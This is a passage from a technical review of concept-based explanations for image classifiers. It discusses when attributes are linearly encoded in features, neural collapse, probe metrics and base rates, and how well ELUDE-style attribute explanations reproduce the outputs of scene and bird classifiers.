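Graded scores can evade this limit. The vectors $(1, 0, 0.9)$ and $(0, 1, 0.9)$ also detect $a$ and $b$ without error at a threshold of 0.95, but each score now includes some of the third feature. The sum of the two scores separates the classes perfectly at a threshold of 2.4:

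| $a$ | $b$ | Class | Label rule $a + b - 0.5$ | Sum of the tilted scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5, correct | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5, correct | 2.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5, correct | 2.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.5, wrong | 2.0 |

Different vectors can therefore detect the same attribute perfectly, and which one is chosen can determine whether an explanation appears to work. The class weight vector $(0, 0, 1)$ is outside the span of the tilted vectors too. When a class weight vector is in the span, the explanation's scores are guaranteed to match the classifier's, but their decisions can match even when it is not.

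An example of the opposite case is a network with one feature, which is 1 for water birds and 0 for land birds. Of 100 photographs, 50 show water birds and 50 show land birds. Three of the water birds stand on land, and two of the land birds stand in front of water. The explanation "water means water bird" therefore agrees with the network on 95 photographs, although the network does not encode water separately from the class.

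A probe for "water" would not expose the problem, because it can also be right on 95 images by predicting the attribute from the class. It gets only the five exceptions wrong. The feature is constant within each class, so no rule based on it can tell the birds with water from those without. Measuring decodability separately within each class reveals this failure, which overall accuracy hides.

### What training requires

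The pressure towards linear separability that Alain and Bengio described applies to the classes. Training makes no such demand for attributes.

In *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning*, Sevetlidis (2026) works out what information a training objective requires a representation to keep. For cross-entropy, that information is the probability of each class given the image. An optimal network may therefore give two images with the same class probabilities the same features, even if the images differ in other ways.

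Networks often keep more information than their training labels require. Sevetlidis took a ResNet-18 already trained on ImageNet and trained it further to recognize 40 biological families in wildlife photographs from iNaturalist. A linear rule on its 512 features then identified the species, out of 277, with 42.9% accuracy, compared with 54.2% when the network was trained on species labels. Before any training on families, the accuracy was 46.2%, so most of the species information probably came from ImageNet. Narrowing the final layer to 64 features removed part of this information and lowered the accuracy after family training to 31.5%.

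An artificial example in the same paper shows the loss more clearly. The inputs depended on one variable that determined the class and a second, with five possible values, that did not affect it. When a network with a narrow layer was trained to predict the class, a probe identified the second variable with 20.0% accuracy, which is chance level. A wider layer raised this to 31.3%, so whether a network retains an attribute it does not need depends partly on its capacity.

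### When linear encoding follows from the objective

Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, give conditions under which ordinary classification training must encode the hidden factors behind the images linearly. This is an identifiability result, meaning a proof that the best possible network recovers the true factors up to a simple transformation. Its assumptions are strong:

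- Each image comes from a vector $u$ of $d$ hidden factors, which lies on a sphere of radius 1. The process that turns factors into images is continuous and never produces the same image from two different vectors.
- Each class $c$ has a centre $m_c$ on the sphere, and the factors of its images scatter around it with a density proportional to $e^{\kappa\, m_c \cdot u}$. This is the von Mises–Fisher distribution, roughly a bell curve on a sphere. A larger $\kappa$ means tighter classes.
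- The centres are so varied that every vector in the $d$-dimensional space is a weighted sum of them with weights adding up to one. This takes at least $d + 1$ classes.
- The feature vector has $d$ entries, and training finds the global minimum of the cross-entropy.

The core of the argument is short. If the classes are equally frequent, Bayes' rule gives the log-odds between two classes as

$$\log \frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = \kappa\,(m_c - m_{c'}) \cdot u$$

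The best network reproduces these log-odds, so they must equal its own log-odds, $(w_c - w_{c'}) \cdot f(x)$, for every pair of classes, with any overall scale absorbed into the weights. Because the centres are varied, there are enough independent equations to solve for the features, which gives $f(x) = Au$, where $A$ is an invertible matrix.

An attribute that is present whenever $p \cdot u$ exceeds some threshold is then linearly decodable, with attribute vector $v = A^{-\top}p$. The theorem does not guarantee this for an attribute that depends on the factors in another way, such as "exactly one of these two objects". The linearity comes from the second assumption, which makes the log-odds linear in the hidden factors, and training carries it over to the features.

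In simulations that met the assumptions, a linear map from the features of a network trained on 100 classes recovered five factors with an $R^2$ of 99.8% (100% is perfect). The $R^2$ was 82.1% with 20 factors, and 65.5% with five factors and much tighter classes ($\kappa = 50$ instead of 10). The theorem still applies to the tighter classes, but training evidently works less well in practice when images of the same class differ little.

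Reizinger and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 to classify the object in rendered scenes with known factors. On the Shapes 3D dataset, a linear rule on its features predicted the object's size with a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.21 for a linear rule on the pixels. This is good evidence of linear encoding, but the theorem does not really explain it. Shapes 3D contains every shape in every size, so size does not help predict the class, and the class centres do not vary along that factor. Something else must have preserved size in the features, perhaps convolution and averaging.

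### How many directions the classes can fix

Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, drop the requirement that the classes vary along every factor. Let $n'$ be the number of independent directions in which the factors affect the class log-odds. If the feature vector has at least $n'$ entries, the best network has features

$$f(x) = Au + \nu(u)$$

where the last layer's weights multiply $\nu(u)$ to zero. The part that the class scores read must be linear in the factors. The other part can be nonlinear or arbitrary, since it doesn't affect the training loss.

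With $K$ classes, $n'$ is at most $K-1$, so the theorem guarantees at most one linear direction for a two-class network such as the indoor–outdoor classifier, and at most 15 for 16 scene groups. An attribute that contributes to these directions may not be readable by itself, because several attributes may share a direction. In one simulation, the classes depended on many sparse factors through a smaller number of directions, and the $R^2$ of an ordinary linear rule levelled off at about $n'/n$, where $n$ is the number of factors. For 112 independent factors and 16 classes, that would be at most 15/112, or about 13%. A real probe can do much better, because real attributes are correlated and $\nu(u)$ may carry more information about them.

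A decoder that searched for the solution with the fewest active factors recovered nearly all of them from the same directions. This works if at most $k$ factors are active at once and no combination of up to $2k$ factors cancels out in the projection. So information about an attribute can be fully present even if a linear decoder can't recover it.

Zhou and Klindt prove that the best encoder is generally nonlinear if the feature vector has fewer than $n'$ entries. A ResNet-18 has 512 features, which is enough for the 365 classes of Places365. It could have too few for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet if the log-odds use more than 512 directions, but the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50 would be enough.

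Both theorems assume that the image determines every hidden factor. A photograph in which a door blocks half the bed violates this assumption. The theorems also describe a perfectly trained network whose class probabilities reflect the true uncertainty about the class. Real training uses a finite set of images with one fixed label each, and the network can keep lowering its loss by assigning those labels higher probabilities.

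### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied what happens when training continues after the network classifies practically all its training images correctly. Across seven datasets and three types of convolutional network, they trained 480 models and observed four tendencies, which they called neural collapse:

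- The feature vectors of training images in the same class converge to their class average, so the variation within classes shrinks towards zero.
- The class averages, measured from their common centre, become equally long and equally far apart.
- The weight vector of each class lines up with its class average.
- The network's decision becomes a choice of the nearest class average.

If the first tendency ran to completion, the features would contain only the class, as in the example with the water birds. It is possible to calculate what a linear rule could then still read. Let $\pi_k$ be the share of images in class $k$ and $q_{jk}$ the share of those that show attribute $j$. No rule could do better than giving each class its more common label, which has the accuracy

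$$\sum_k \pi_k \max(q_{jk},\, 1 - q_{jk})$$

A linear rule can reach this value because a linear threshold can divide the equally spaced class averages into any two groups. Under complete collapse, an attribute shared by all or none of the images in each class would stay perfectly decodable, while one that appears in half the images of every class could be decoded only at chance. Collapse would therefore preserve the attributes that define classes and erase those that vary within them, such as whether a bedroom has a window.

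The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) takes roughly this view and describes information not needed for classification as "severely lost". *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) compares two layers of one network on eight other image collections. In the strongly collapsed layer, a standard measure of variation within classes relative to variation between them was 0.088, and the average error on the new collections was 84.4%. In an earlier layer, the measure was 3.79 and the error was 57.4%. The layers also differ in other ways, so collapse may not explain the whole gap in error.

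Most recent measurements suggest that collapse is far from complete on difficult tasks. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) puts the ratio at around 0.0001 for handwritten digits but above 1 for a reduced version of ImageNet. In *The Sign Code* (2026), the ratio stayed above 1 for most of the networks tested; a value below 0.1 would count as meaningful collapse. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found no strong evidence of collapse in a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds placed on land and water backgrounds, even after more than three times the usual number of training steps.

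Theory gives a reason to expect such differences. Wu and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, prove for a three-layer network that the remaining loss and the size of its gradient control how close the features are to collapse. The proof covers a much simpler network, but it is consistent with the observation that tasks with a substantial remaining loss show less collapse. A scene classifier that still makes many errors on its training images has not entered the training phase that Papyan and colleagues describe.

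A small ratio also doesn't prove that information is lost. If the variation within a class shrinks to a hundredth of its size but keeps its pattern, a linear rule can compensate with weights a hundred times larger, unless noise or a penalty on large weights prevents this. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, into five pairs and trained a network on the five labels until its features appeared to have collapsed. Clustering the features without labels still recovered the original ten classes. But subtle attributes may not survive collapse as easily as whole categories do.

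The degree of collapse also depends on which images are used for the explanation. Papyan and colleagues measured collapse on training images, and *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that it did not carry over to test images in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. A probe dataset usually consists of images that the network has not trained on, so their features will tend to vary more within each class. Neural collapse is therefore a reason to expect some attributes to be hard to read, but how hard they are has to be measured.

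### Bounds on the output error

Even attributes that are all readable may be too few to reproduce the network's outputs. Kůr and colleagues derive a bound on the resulting error for methods that compress the feature vector into a list of values $C(x)$ and use a decoder $D$ to reconstruct the features from that list. They define three errors, each a root mean square over images:

- The reconstruction error, $\mathrm{RE}$, is the difference between the original features and the reconstructed ones.
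- The fidelity error, $\mathrm{FE}$, is the difference between the network's scores and the scores that its own last layer gives for the reconstructed features.
- The model completeness error, $\mathrm{MCE}$, is the lowest error with which any function of $C(x)$ can reproduce the network's scores.

They satisfy

$$\mathrm{MCE} \le \mathrm{FE} \le L_g\,\mathrm{RE}$$

where $L_g$ is the Lipschitz constant of the prediction head, the largest factor by which the head can magnify a difference in its input. For a linear last layer, it is the largest singular value of the weight matrix. The first inequality holds because decoding the list and applying the original last layer is one of the functions that $\mathrm{MCE}$ considers. The second follows from the definition of $L_g$.

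Kůr and colleagues tested the bounds on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using five methods that find 5, 25 or 50 unnamed features. The fidelity error was about a quarter of the upper bound at the second-to-last layer, and about a tenth at the end of the last convolutional stage, before averaging over positions. The bound covers the worst case, in which all reconstruction errors point in the direction to which the last layer is most sensitive, but the real errors were spread over many directions. At the convolutional stage, errors at different positions also partly cancelled out.

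The first inequality had less slack. Replacing the decoded last layer with newly fitted functions, including nonlinear ones, lowered the error by at most about 9%, so the original linear layer was close to the best rule found for these compressed features. The true minimum error could be lower, since no experiment can try every function.

The looseness matters for attributes because a short list will usually reconstruct the features poorly. A two-class network's decision depends on only one direction in, say, a 512-dimensional feature space. A list that captures only this direction has a large reconstruction error, but its fidelity error is zero apart from any score common to both classes. A small reconstruction error is therefore reassuring, but a large one doesn't show that the explanation is bad.

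Probes for named attributes have no decoder, so Kůr and colleagues say the guarantees don't apply directly to these probes. Fitting a linear map from the attribute values back to the features would provide one. The proof works for any list of values, so it would then cover human labels as well as scores.

The bounds limit errors in the class scores, which is different from guaranteeing the same predicted class. If the vector of score errors on an image has length $\epsilon$, the difference between any two class scores changes by at most $\sqrt{2}\,\epsilon$. The predicted class therefore stays the same when its score leads every other score by more than $\sqrt{2}\,\epsilon$. Even when the average error is small, the predicted class can change on images where this lead is narrow.

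None of these errors depends on what the values mean, which Kůr and colleagues leave to separate evaluation. Swapping the names "sky" and "floor" in a list of attributes would leave all three errors unchanged.

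## Probing: how well attributes can be read from the features

Theory cannot settle how much a real network's features reveal about attributes, so researchers measure it with linear probes. They freeze the trained network, run labelled images through it, and fit a logistic regression that predicts one attribute from the feature vector:

$$P(a_j = 1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(v_j \cdot f(x) - t_j)}}$$

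The fit adjusts only the attribute vector $v_j$ and the threshold $t_j$, usually with a penalty on large weights. The researchers then score the probe on held-out images.

### What the scores measure

Plain accuracy is uninformative for rare attributes. Ramaswamy and colleagues report that dogs appear in 0.5% of ADE20K images, so a probe that always answers "no dog" would be right 99.5% of the time. Two other measures look at how the probe ranks the images:

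- AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random image with the attribute gets a higher score than a random image without it. Guessing gives 50%.
- Average precision starts from a list of images sorted by score, highest first. At each image that has the attribute, it takes the share of images up to that point that have it, and then averages these shares. Guessing gives roughly the base rate, which is the share of all images with the attribute.

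Mean average precision is the average of the second measure over many attributes.

The base rate has no effect on AUC but a large effect on precision. Suppose a probe detects a share $h$ of the images with an attribute and raises a false alarm on a share $q$ of the others. If the base rate is $\pi$, the share of its detections that are correct is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi h}{\pi h + (1-\pi)\,q}$$

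With $h = 80\%$ and $q = 5\%$, the same probe has very different precision in different collections:

| Base rate | Where it occurs | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | a balanced test set | 94% |
| 16.7% | chairs in ADE20K | 76% |
| 1 in 21 | one positive example for every 20 negative ones | 44% |
| 1 in 200 | dogs in ADE20K | 7% |
| 1 in 365 | one scene class out of 365 | 4% |

Normalised average precision removes these differences by replacing each attribute's real frequency with one fixed value of $\pi$, so that common and rare attributes can be compared. The score still depends on the chosen value, and a low value gives even a good probe a low score.

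### Why one study reports 80% and another 8%

To build IBD, Zhou and colleagues trained probes for 660 objects and parts on the last convolutional layer of four networks trained on Places365. Mean average precision was 0.625 for AlexNet, 0.691 for VGG16, 0.784 for ResNet-18 and 0.804 for ResNet-50, so attributes were easier to read from the newer networks.

Five years later, Ramaswamy and colleagues obtained figures that seem to contradict this. They fitted logistic regressions to the feature vectors of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. They also tried features from a Places365 network and found no significant difference. With the base rate fixed at 1 in 365, the median normalised average precision was 7.6% for Broden attributes and 37.5% for the Places365 scene classes. For birds, with a base rate of 1 in 200, the medians were 2.3% for attributes and 65.9% for species.

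Part of the gap comes from the base rate. Zhou and colleagues' training data had 20 negative examples for every positive one. If their validation data had about the same ratio, and if the scores of positive and negative examples follow two bell curves of equal width, an average precision of 79% at a base rate of 1 in 21 would correspond to roughly 40% at 1 in 365. That is still far above 7.6%.

Location probably explains much of the remaining difference. IBD's probes classify single positions, while Ramaswamy and colleagues' probes use only the average over all 49 positions. In a kitchen image, a cup that fills one position contributes only 1/49 of that average. The two results also use different summary statistics, a mean and a median, and a few very easy attributes can raise the mean without affecting the median.

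The probes are also better than the low figures suggest. In another experiment in the same paper, Ramaswamy and colleagues compared probe datasets by fitting probes for 32 attributes that each appear in more than 1% of the images. The mean AUC was 92.0% on ADE20K and 88.1% on Pascal, another part of Broden. On ADE20K, "ceiling" reached 96.6% and "bag" 79.4%. Under the bell-curve assumption, an AUC of 90% corresponds to a normalised average precision of about 8% at a base rate of 1 in 365, which is close to the median for all Broden attributes. A typical probe therefore ranks images far better than chance, but most of its detections would be wrong if the attribute were as rare as one scene class in 365. The bird attributes are harder to read, with a median of 2.3% that corresponds to an AUC of about 77%.

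### Can a class be easier to learn than its attributes?

Ramaswamy and colleagues use these results to question whether explanations are correct. They argue that explaining "bedroom" by "bed" assumes the network learns to detect beds and then uses them to predict bedrooms. If beds are harder to learn than bedrooms, the network can't be working this way. They conclude that an explanation should use only attributes easier to learn than the class, and they call learnability a necessary condition for correctness.

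They compared ten randomly chosen scene classes with the five attributes that had the largest coefficients in IBD's explanation of each class. Of the 50 attributes, 36 had a lower normalised average precision than the class they explained. All five attributes scored lower than the class for "bathroom" (43.3%) and "kitchen" (33.9%). The highest-scoring attributes were "toilet" (39.9%) for bathroom and "work surface" (24.8%) for kitchen.

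The principle doesn't hold in general, because a classifier can combine many unreliable signals into a more reliable one. Suppose half of all photographs show bedrooms, and each of nine attributes appears in 80% of bedrooms and 20% of other rooms, independently of the rest. The network has one feature per attribute, each correct 80% of the time. A rule that classifies a photograph as a bedroom when at least five of the nine features are active is correct on about 87% of photographs. No probe on these features, linear or not, can exceed 80% for any single attribute, so the class is easier to read than any of the attributes the network computes it from. Even knowing for certain whether the room is a bedroom wouldn't raise the 80% limit, because the room type also predicts each attribute only 80% of the time.

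The comparison also gave the classes an advantage. All the network's layers were trained to predict them, using nearly 5,000 photographs per class. For the attributes, Ramaswamy and colleagues trained only a linear rule on top of the finished network, using about 12,000 ADE20K images in total. They included every attribute with more than ten positive examples, so some probes had very few to learn from. A fairer test would fit probes for classes and attributes on the same frozen features, with equal numbers of examples.

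Low attribute scores are a problem for explanations whether or not the class scores higher. IBD's explanation of "art gallery" includes "sculpture", for which Ramaswamy and colleagues' probe scored only 0.7%. If IBD's own vector for "sculpture" is similarly poor at finding sculptures, it still contributes to the class score but has the wrong name. ELUDE avoids this error by using human labels. However, if the features contain no information about sculptures, a nonzero weight on that label must reflect something else in the same pictures.

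### Attributes spread over many units

A probe can use all the features at once, whereas Network Dissection looked for the meaning of single units. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) compared the two approaches on Broden, mainly with AlexNet trained on ImageNet. For each attribute, they fitted a probe to all the units in a layer, then refitted it using only the units with the largest absolute weights.

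In the last convolutional layer, the full probe classified images at least as well as the best single unit for 88.1% of attributes. For most categories of attribute, accuracy stopped improving at about 50 units, although for scenes it stopped at about 15. Fong and Vedaldi cite a 2014 study by Agrawal and colleagues, which similarly found that most object classes in the Pascal dataset required more than a few units. Attributes also share units. For example, one unit in AlexNet's last convolutional layer responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows.

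The exceptions were mostly due to a lack of data. In the last convolutional layer, the full probe did worse than a single unit on 133 attributes, and 103 of those had at most 20 positive training images. This supports the concern that poor scores on Ramaswamy and colleagues' rarest attributes may reflect too few examples rather than missing information.

Net2Vec also shows that whole-image probes depend strongly on context. Fong and Vedaldi measured the cosine similarity between attribute vectors, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the whole-image probes, the vector for "bedroom" had a similarity of 0.90 with "headboard", 0.85 with "bed" and 0.84 with "pillow". A "headboard" probe can evidently do well by recognizing bedrooms. Probes trained to outline objects rely more on what an object looks like and less on what appears with it. In these probes, the nearest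 neighbours of "dog" were "cat" and "horse", whereas in the whole-image probes they were "muzzle" and "paw".

### The case for curved boundaries

A linear probe can also fail because the attribute is present in the features but not along a single direction. *Concept Gradient* (2022) argues that linear fits are likely to be poor for all but trivial attributes. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) gives an example in which tigers, zebras, lions and cows form clusters at the corners of a square, with the two striped animals at opposite corners. A straight line can separate any one class from the other three, but no straight line can separate the striped animals from the plain ones.

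Their alternative describes an attribute by a region of feature space that may have a curved boundary and several separate parts. They fit it using a support vector classifier with a radial kernel, so an image's score depends on how close its features are to those of labelled examples. For each of 112 bird attributes in CUB, they trained on 200 images with the attribute and 200 without, and tested on a balanced set of 100 other images.

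At the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50 trained further on the birds, the curved classifier was only slightly more accurate than the linear one. It was right 89% of the time and the linear one 87%, each with an uncertainty of one point. Crabbé and van der Schaar report a larger advantage for Inception-V3, where the curved classifier reached 93%.

The drawing has only two dimensions, so it makes the striped animals look like a more serious obstacle than they are. With enough dimensions, a flat boundary can divide compact clusters into any two groups, as it can with the class averages in neural collapse. Dividing 200 bird species this way takes 199 dimensions, and a ResNet-50's features have 2,048.

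The experiment also doesn't show directly that the attributes are curved. With 400 training images and 2,048 features, a flat boundary can almost always separate the training images perfectly, whatever their labels. Many such boundaries fit, so the linear probe's errors on new images come at least partly from learning the wrong one. A different penalty or more training images might close some of the gap.

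The 87% is also hard to compare with Ramaswamy and colleagues' 2.3% for bird attributes. Crabbé and van der Schaar used balanced test sets, a network trained on these species, and attributes that can be unambiguously associated with the species. A probe can then predict "yellow wing" from the species without detecting the wing's colour.

The linear probe's result is more relevant to explanations at the last layer, because the class scores are weighted sums of the features and so the last layer can't apply a curved boundary. If the features represent "striped" only as separate clusters for tigers and zebras, the last layer can respond to either cluster, but it has no single direction for stripes to weight.

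### Controls for a probe

A high probe score can come from the probe, the input images or the training labels, so it needs a baseline. One option is to shuffle the attribute labels among the images and fit the probe again. Crabbé and van der Schaar did this 25 times for each bird attribute. Nearly all their probes beat the shuffled versions at the 5% significance level, and the exceptions were at two intermediate layers of Inception-V3. The test rules out luck, but it is easy to pass. With 200 positive and 200 negative examples, a probe will beat its shuffled versions even if the link between features and labels is modest or comes entirely from context.

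Another control is to fit the same probe to a network with the same design but random parameters. Random filters still pass on some information about colour and texture, which may be enough to detect "sky" or "grass" fairly well. Only the improvement over the untrained network is due to training. IBD and *Net2Vec* compare trained networks with each other, so they show which of these makes attributes easier to read but not how much training contributed. A simpler version of this control is to probe the raw pixels, as Reizinger and colleagues did in the test on rendered scenes described in the previous section.

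In a related experiment, Rocchi and colleagues found that an uninformative baseline can score high. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a feature vector as a longer list of mostly zero values, and predicted a concept bottleneck's attribute scores from that list with a linear map. On CUB with a ResNet-50, the $R^2$ was 0.96 for a trained autoencoder and 0.85 for one with random parameters. On ImageNet, it was 0.71 and 0.32. The underlying ResNet-50 was trained with both autoencoders, and the target was another model's scores rather than human labels, so this experiment doesn't replace a probe of an untrained network. But it does show that an $R^2$ of 0.85 on CUB is weak evidence of meaningful directions.

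The within-class test from the previous section is needed to tell whether a "headboard" probe detects headboards or bedrooms. Here, the test compares bedrooms with and without a visible headboard. Controls that use shuffled labels or an untrained network cannot distinguish the two possibilities.

### Probes on current networks

Recent vision models often learn from images without class labels, or from images paired with text. *DINOv3* (2025) presents a model trained on images without class labels, with about seven billion parameters. A linear classifier on its frozen features reached 92.4% on the bird species in CUB, 81.1% on a set of scenes and 87.2% on the Describable Textures Dataset, which is also the source of Broden's texture labels. Textures count as attributes in this report, so the texture result is good evidence that a current network encodes at least some attributes linearly. However,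 this task is easier than most attribute probing because each picture has only one texture to identify, while an explanation may require detecting striped cushions somewhere in a furnished room.

de Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026), in *Decoder-as-a-Probe*, tested a much wider range of attributes on Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that answers questions about images. Its vision part turns an image into a grid of feature vectors, which its language part then reads. They cropped photographs around single objects, averaged the vectors over each object, and fitted linear probes for 570 attributes, using 16 positive and 16 negative examples for each. The probes were right 69.6% of the time on average. The full model, when asked whether the object had the attribute, was right 83.0% of the time. The probes' results were almost the same for the larger Qwen3-VL-8B (69.7%) and for InternVL3.5-8B (68.9%),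 a model from another family.

The gap between the probe and the model varied with the kind of attribute. When choosing among four colours, the probe was right 55.0% of the time and the model 90.0%. When choosing among four object names, the probe did better than the model, at 86.8% against 82.3%. De Senneville and colleagues explain that a probe trained on few examples picks up the most prominent information in the features, which is the object's identity.

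De Senneville and colleagues also derived a linear rule for colour from the model itself, by approximating how the model's answer to a question about colour changes with the image features. With the same number of example images as the ordinary probe, 16 per colour, this rule chose the right colour 72.5% of the time. The ordinary probe's low score therefore does not mean that colour is encoded nonlinearly, since a better linear rule existed in the same features and the probe failed to find it. The median attribute in their dataset has only 94 labelled training examples, so scarce labels are likely to limit ordinary probes for many attributes even when the features encode them well.

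## Fitting real classifiers: how much of the output attributes account for

Probes measure what a network's features reveal about attributes, but not whether attributes account for the classes the network outputs. The direct test is to fit an explanation to those outputs and count how often it predicts the network's class on new images. Ramaswamy and colleagues did this with ELUDE in 2022 for three scene classifiers and two bird classifiers.

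The scene classifiers were versions of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, with 2, 16 or 365 classes. The probe dataset was ADE20K. Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted the explanations to 11,839 of its images, used another 3,947 to choose settings such as the rank of the remainder, and measured agreement on a further 3,947. For the classifiers with 2 and 16 classes, they started with the 112 objects and parts that appeared in at least 150 of the fitting images.

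### From two scene classes to 365

Six attributes reached 95.7% agreement with the indoor–outdoor classifier, 2 points below the ceiling of 97.7%. For the classifier with 16 scene groups, 29 attributes reached only 46.2% agreement, almost 32 points below the ceiling of 78.0%.

The 46.2% is an average over images and hides large differences between groups. For each group, the table gives the share of the network's choices that the explanation matched, along with some of the attributes that had large positive or negative weights:

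| Scene group | Share matched | Examples of important attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Home/hotel | 99.0% | bed, sky, sink |
| Commercial buildings/towns | 93.5% | building, skyscraper, wall |
| Water/ice/snow | 60.6% | wall, building, mountain |
| Forest/field/jungle | 40.2% | wall, floor, tree |
| Workplace | 14.2% | sky, tree, bed |
| Shopping/dining | 12.4% | sky, shelf, person |
| Cultural/historical | 6.5% | floor, building, car |
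| Cabins/gardens/farms | 4.7% | floor, tree, plant |
| Outdoor transport | 3.2% | floor, wall, car |
| Seven other groups | 0.0% each | only one to three per group, mostly wall, sky and floor |

If all 16 groups counted equally, the average would be 20.9%. The average over images is more than twice as high because the groups the explanation matches well are also common in ADE20K. Ramaswamy and colleagues mention this imbalance and give home/hotel as an example of a common group.

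A majority-class baseline would show how much of the 46.2% requires any attributes at all. If home/hotel is the most common group, the baseline is a rule that always answers "home/hotel", and its agreement equals the share of images that the network puts in that group. This share can be at most 46.7%, because 99.0% of it counts towards the 46.2%. The exact value matters a lot. Let $A$ be the agreement of the attributes, $B$ that of the baseline and $C$ the ceiling. The attributes then achieve

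$$\frac{A - B}{C - B}$$

of the possible improvement over the baseline. For the 16 groups, this is 45% if the baseline is 20%, but only 26% if the baseline is 35%. For the indoor–outdoor classifier, it is 96% with a baseline of 50% and still 93% with a baseline of 70%, so that result is much more secure.

The equal-weight average doesn't depend on the size of the groups. Always answering "home/hotel" would match 100% of one group and nothing in the other 15, for an average of 6.3%. The attributes average 20.9%, which is clearly better, so they help distinguish several groups, but they describe the classifier as a whole much less well than one would think from the 46.2% figure.

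The zeros don't prove that attributes are irrelevant to those seven groups, because the sparsity penalty is harder on rare groups. The software that Ramaswamy and colleagues used fits each group separately against all the others. The error is a sum over images, so an attribute that helps with 50 images reduces the error less than one that helps with 1,000, and the penalty is more likely to remove that attribute. For "indoor sports/leisure", the only surviving attribute was "sky", which counts against the group. Giving each group equal weight in the fit would show how much of the failure is due to the attributes.

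A later comparison also suggests that the explanations of rare groups are unreliable. In *UFO*, Ramaswamy and colleagues explained each group again using the same labels and target, but limited each explanation to eight attributes instead of using ELUDE's penalty. The new lists overlapped more with ELUDE's for common groups than for rare ones.

For the 365-class network, Ramaswamy and colleagues used the 660 attributes from IBD. On ADE20K, the network predicted 121 of the scenes more than 25 times each. The attributes alone never matched its prediction for 46 of these, including "berth" and "arcade". They matched it more than 80% of the time for only eight: home office, bedroom, kitchen, dining room, bathroom, highway, street and skyscraper. With a remainder, overall agreement passed 65% at rank 32 and 70% at rank 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues state no ceiling for this classifier, so it is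 unclear how much was still missing at rank 64.

The ELUDE paper also compares ELUDE's attributes with IBD's for six randomly chosen scenes and concludes that the important attributes tend to agree. The lists offer modest support for this. Each method listed six attributes per scene, and the two shared only 8 of a possible 36. They had three in common for "movie theater" (silver screen, stage and seat) and none for "embassy". Some of the difference is unavoidable because ELUDE's lists include negative weights, which IBD does not allow.

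### What the remainder adds

For the 16 groups, a remainder of rank 8 raised agreement from 46.2% to more than 75%, closing over 90% of the gap to the ceiling. The share matched within each group began to level off at about this rank.

This improvement shows that the attributes were insufficient. Measuring how much they contribute once the remainder is present would require comparing the combined explanation with a rank-8 remainder fitted without attributes. If that remainder alone reached 73%, for example, the attributes would be adding only two or three points.

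A low rank can also make the remainder seem simpler than it is. For example, a network with 200 classes might compute two numbers from its features that place every image of a class at that class's own point on a unit circle. If each class's weight vector runs from the centre to its point, the correct class always scores highest, because the score is the cosine of the angle between the image's point and the class's direction. A remainder of rank 2 can therefore reproduce all 200 classes without any attributes. Real images scatter around such points, so more directions are needed in practice, but a few unnamed numbers can still determine most of the decision. Ramaswamy and colleagues warn against calling a model sufficiently interpretable just because its remainder has few dimensions.

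Some of the remainder's directions looked meaningful. Ramaswamy and colleagues found castle-like buildings and people eating at rank 4, and golf courses at rank 8. In the rank-4 remainder of the 365-class network, the images at one end of a direction mostly showed collections of objects, while several other directions mixed unrelated scenes. The fit determines only the subspace these directions span, so repeating the training may change these themes.

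The transfer experiment tests the subspace as a whole. Ramaswamy and colleagues split the 365-class network into 16 classifiers, one per group, each choosing among the scenes in its own group. They dropped two that gave almost every image the same class. The other 14 had separate attribute weights but shared the directions $U$. Directions taken from the 16-group explanation did much better than random ones, but directions fitted to each classifier did better still. They also learned the directions from some of the classifiers and applied them to the rest. A rank-64 subspace learned from three classifiers worked about as well as a rank-16 subspace learned from all 14.

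Random directions are a weak baseline, however, because features vary much more along some directions than others. The directions of greatest variation would probably also beat random ones, and finding them requires no knowledge of the classes. The 14 classifiers also came from the same last layer, so the experiment shows transfer only between parts of one scene classifier. A classifier for a different task on the same features might need other directions.

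### Birds

One of the two bird classifiers was a concept bottleneck that Koh and colleagues published in 2020. It first predicts 112 attributes of the bird, such as the colour of its throat, and then computes the species from those predictions. Even so, ELUDE reproduced only 29.4% of its outputs using people's labels for 112 attributes. The bottleneck's predictions are graded scores, which contain information that the labels lack, as the next section explains.

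The other classifier was an ordinary ResNet-18 trained on the same birds, and the labels reproduced 26.6% of its outputs. Because the 200 species are roughly equally frequent, always giving the same answer would match about 0.5% of the outputs. This baseline is much lower than the one for scenes, where the labels reproduced 46.2%, so the lower figures for both bird classifiers don't necessarily mean a worse fit. With a remainder, both models reached more than 80%, so the attributes alone reproduced about a third as many outputs as the attributes and remainder together.

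The difference between the two models is weak evidence for Ramaswamy and colleagues' conclusion that the ordinary network relies less on attributes. The team fitted and tested the explanations on the 5,794 images of CUB's test set, which left about 1,160 for measuring agreement. At that sample size, each agreement figure has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the 2.8-point gap between the models could easily be due to chance.

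The remainders differed more. The bottleneck needed a rank of 8 to pass 80% agreement (the introduction to *ELUDE* gives 16), and the ordinary network, a ResNet-18, needed 32. This seems to support the conclusion, but the bottleneck's remainder came from its 112 attribute scores, whereas the ResNet-18 has 512 features. As a share of the number of features, the two ranks are similar, at 7% for the bottleneck and 6% for the ResNet-18.

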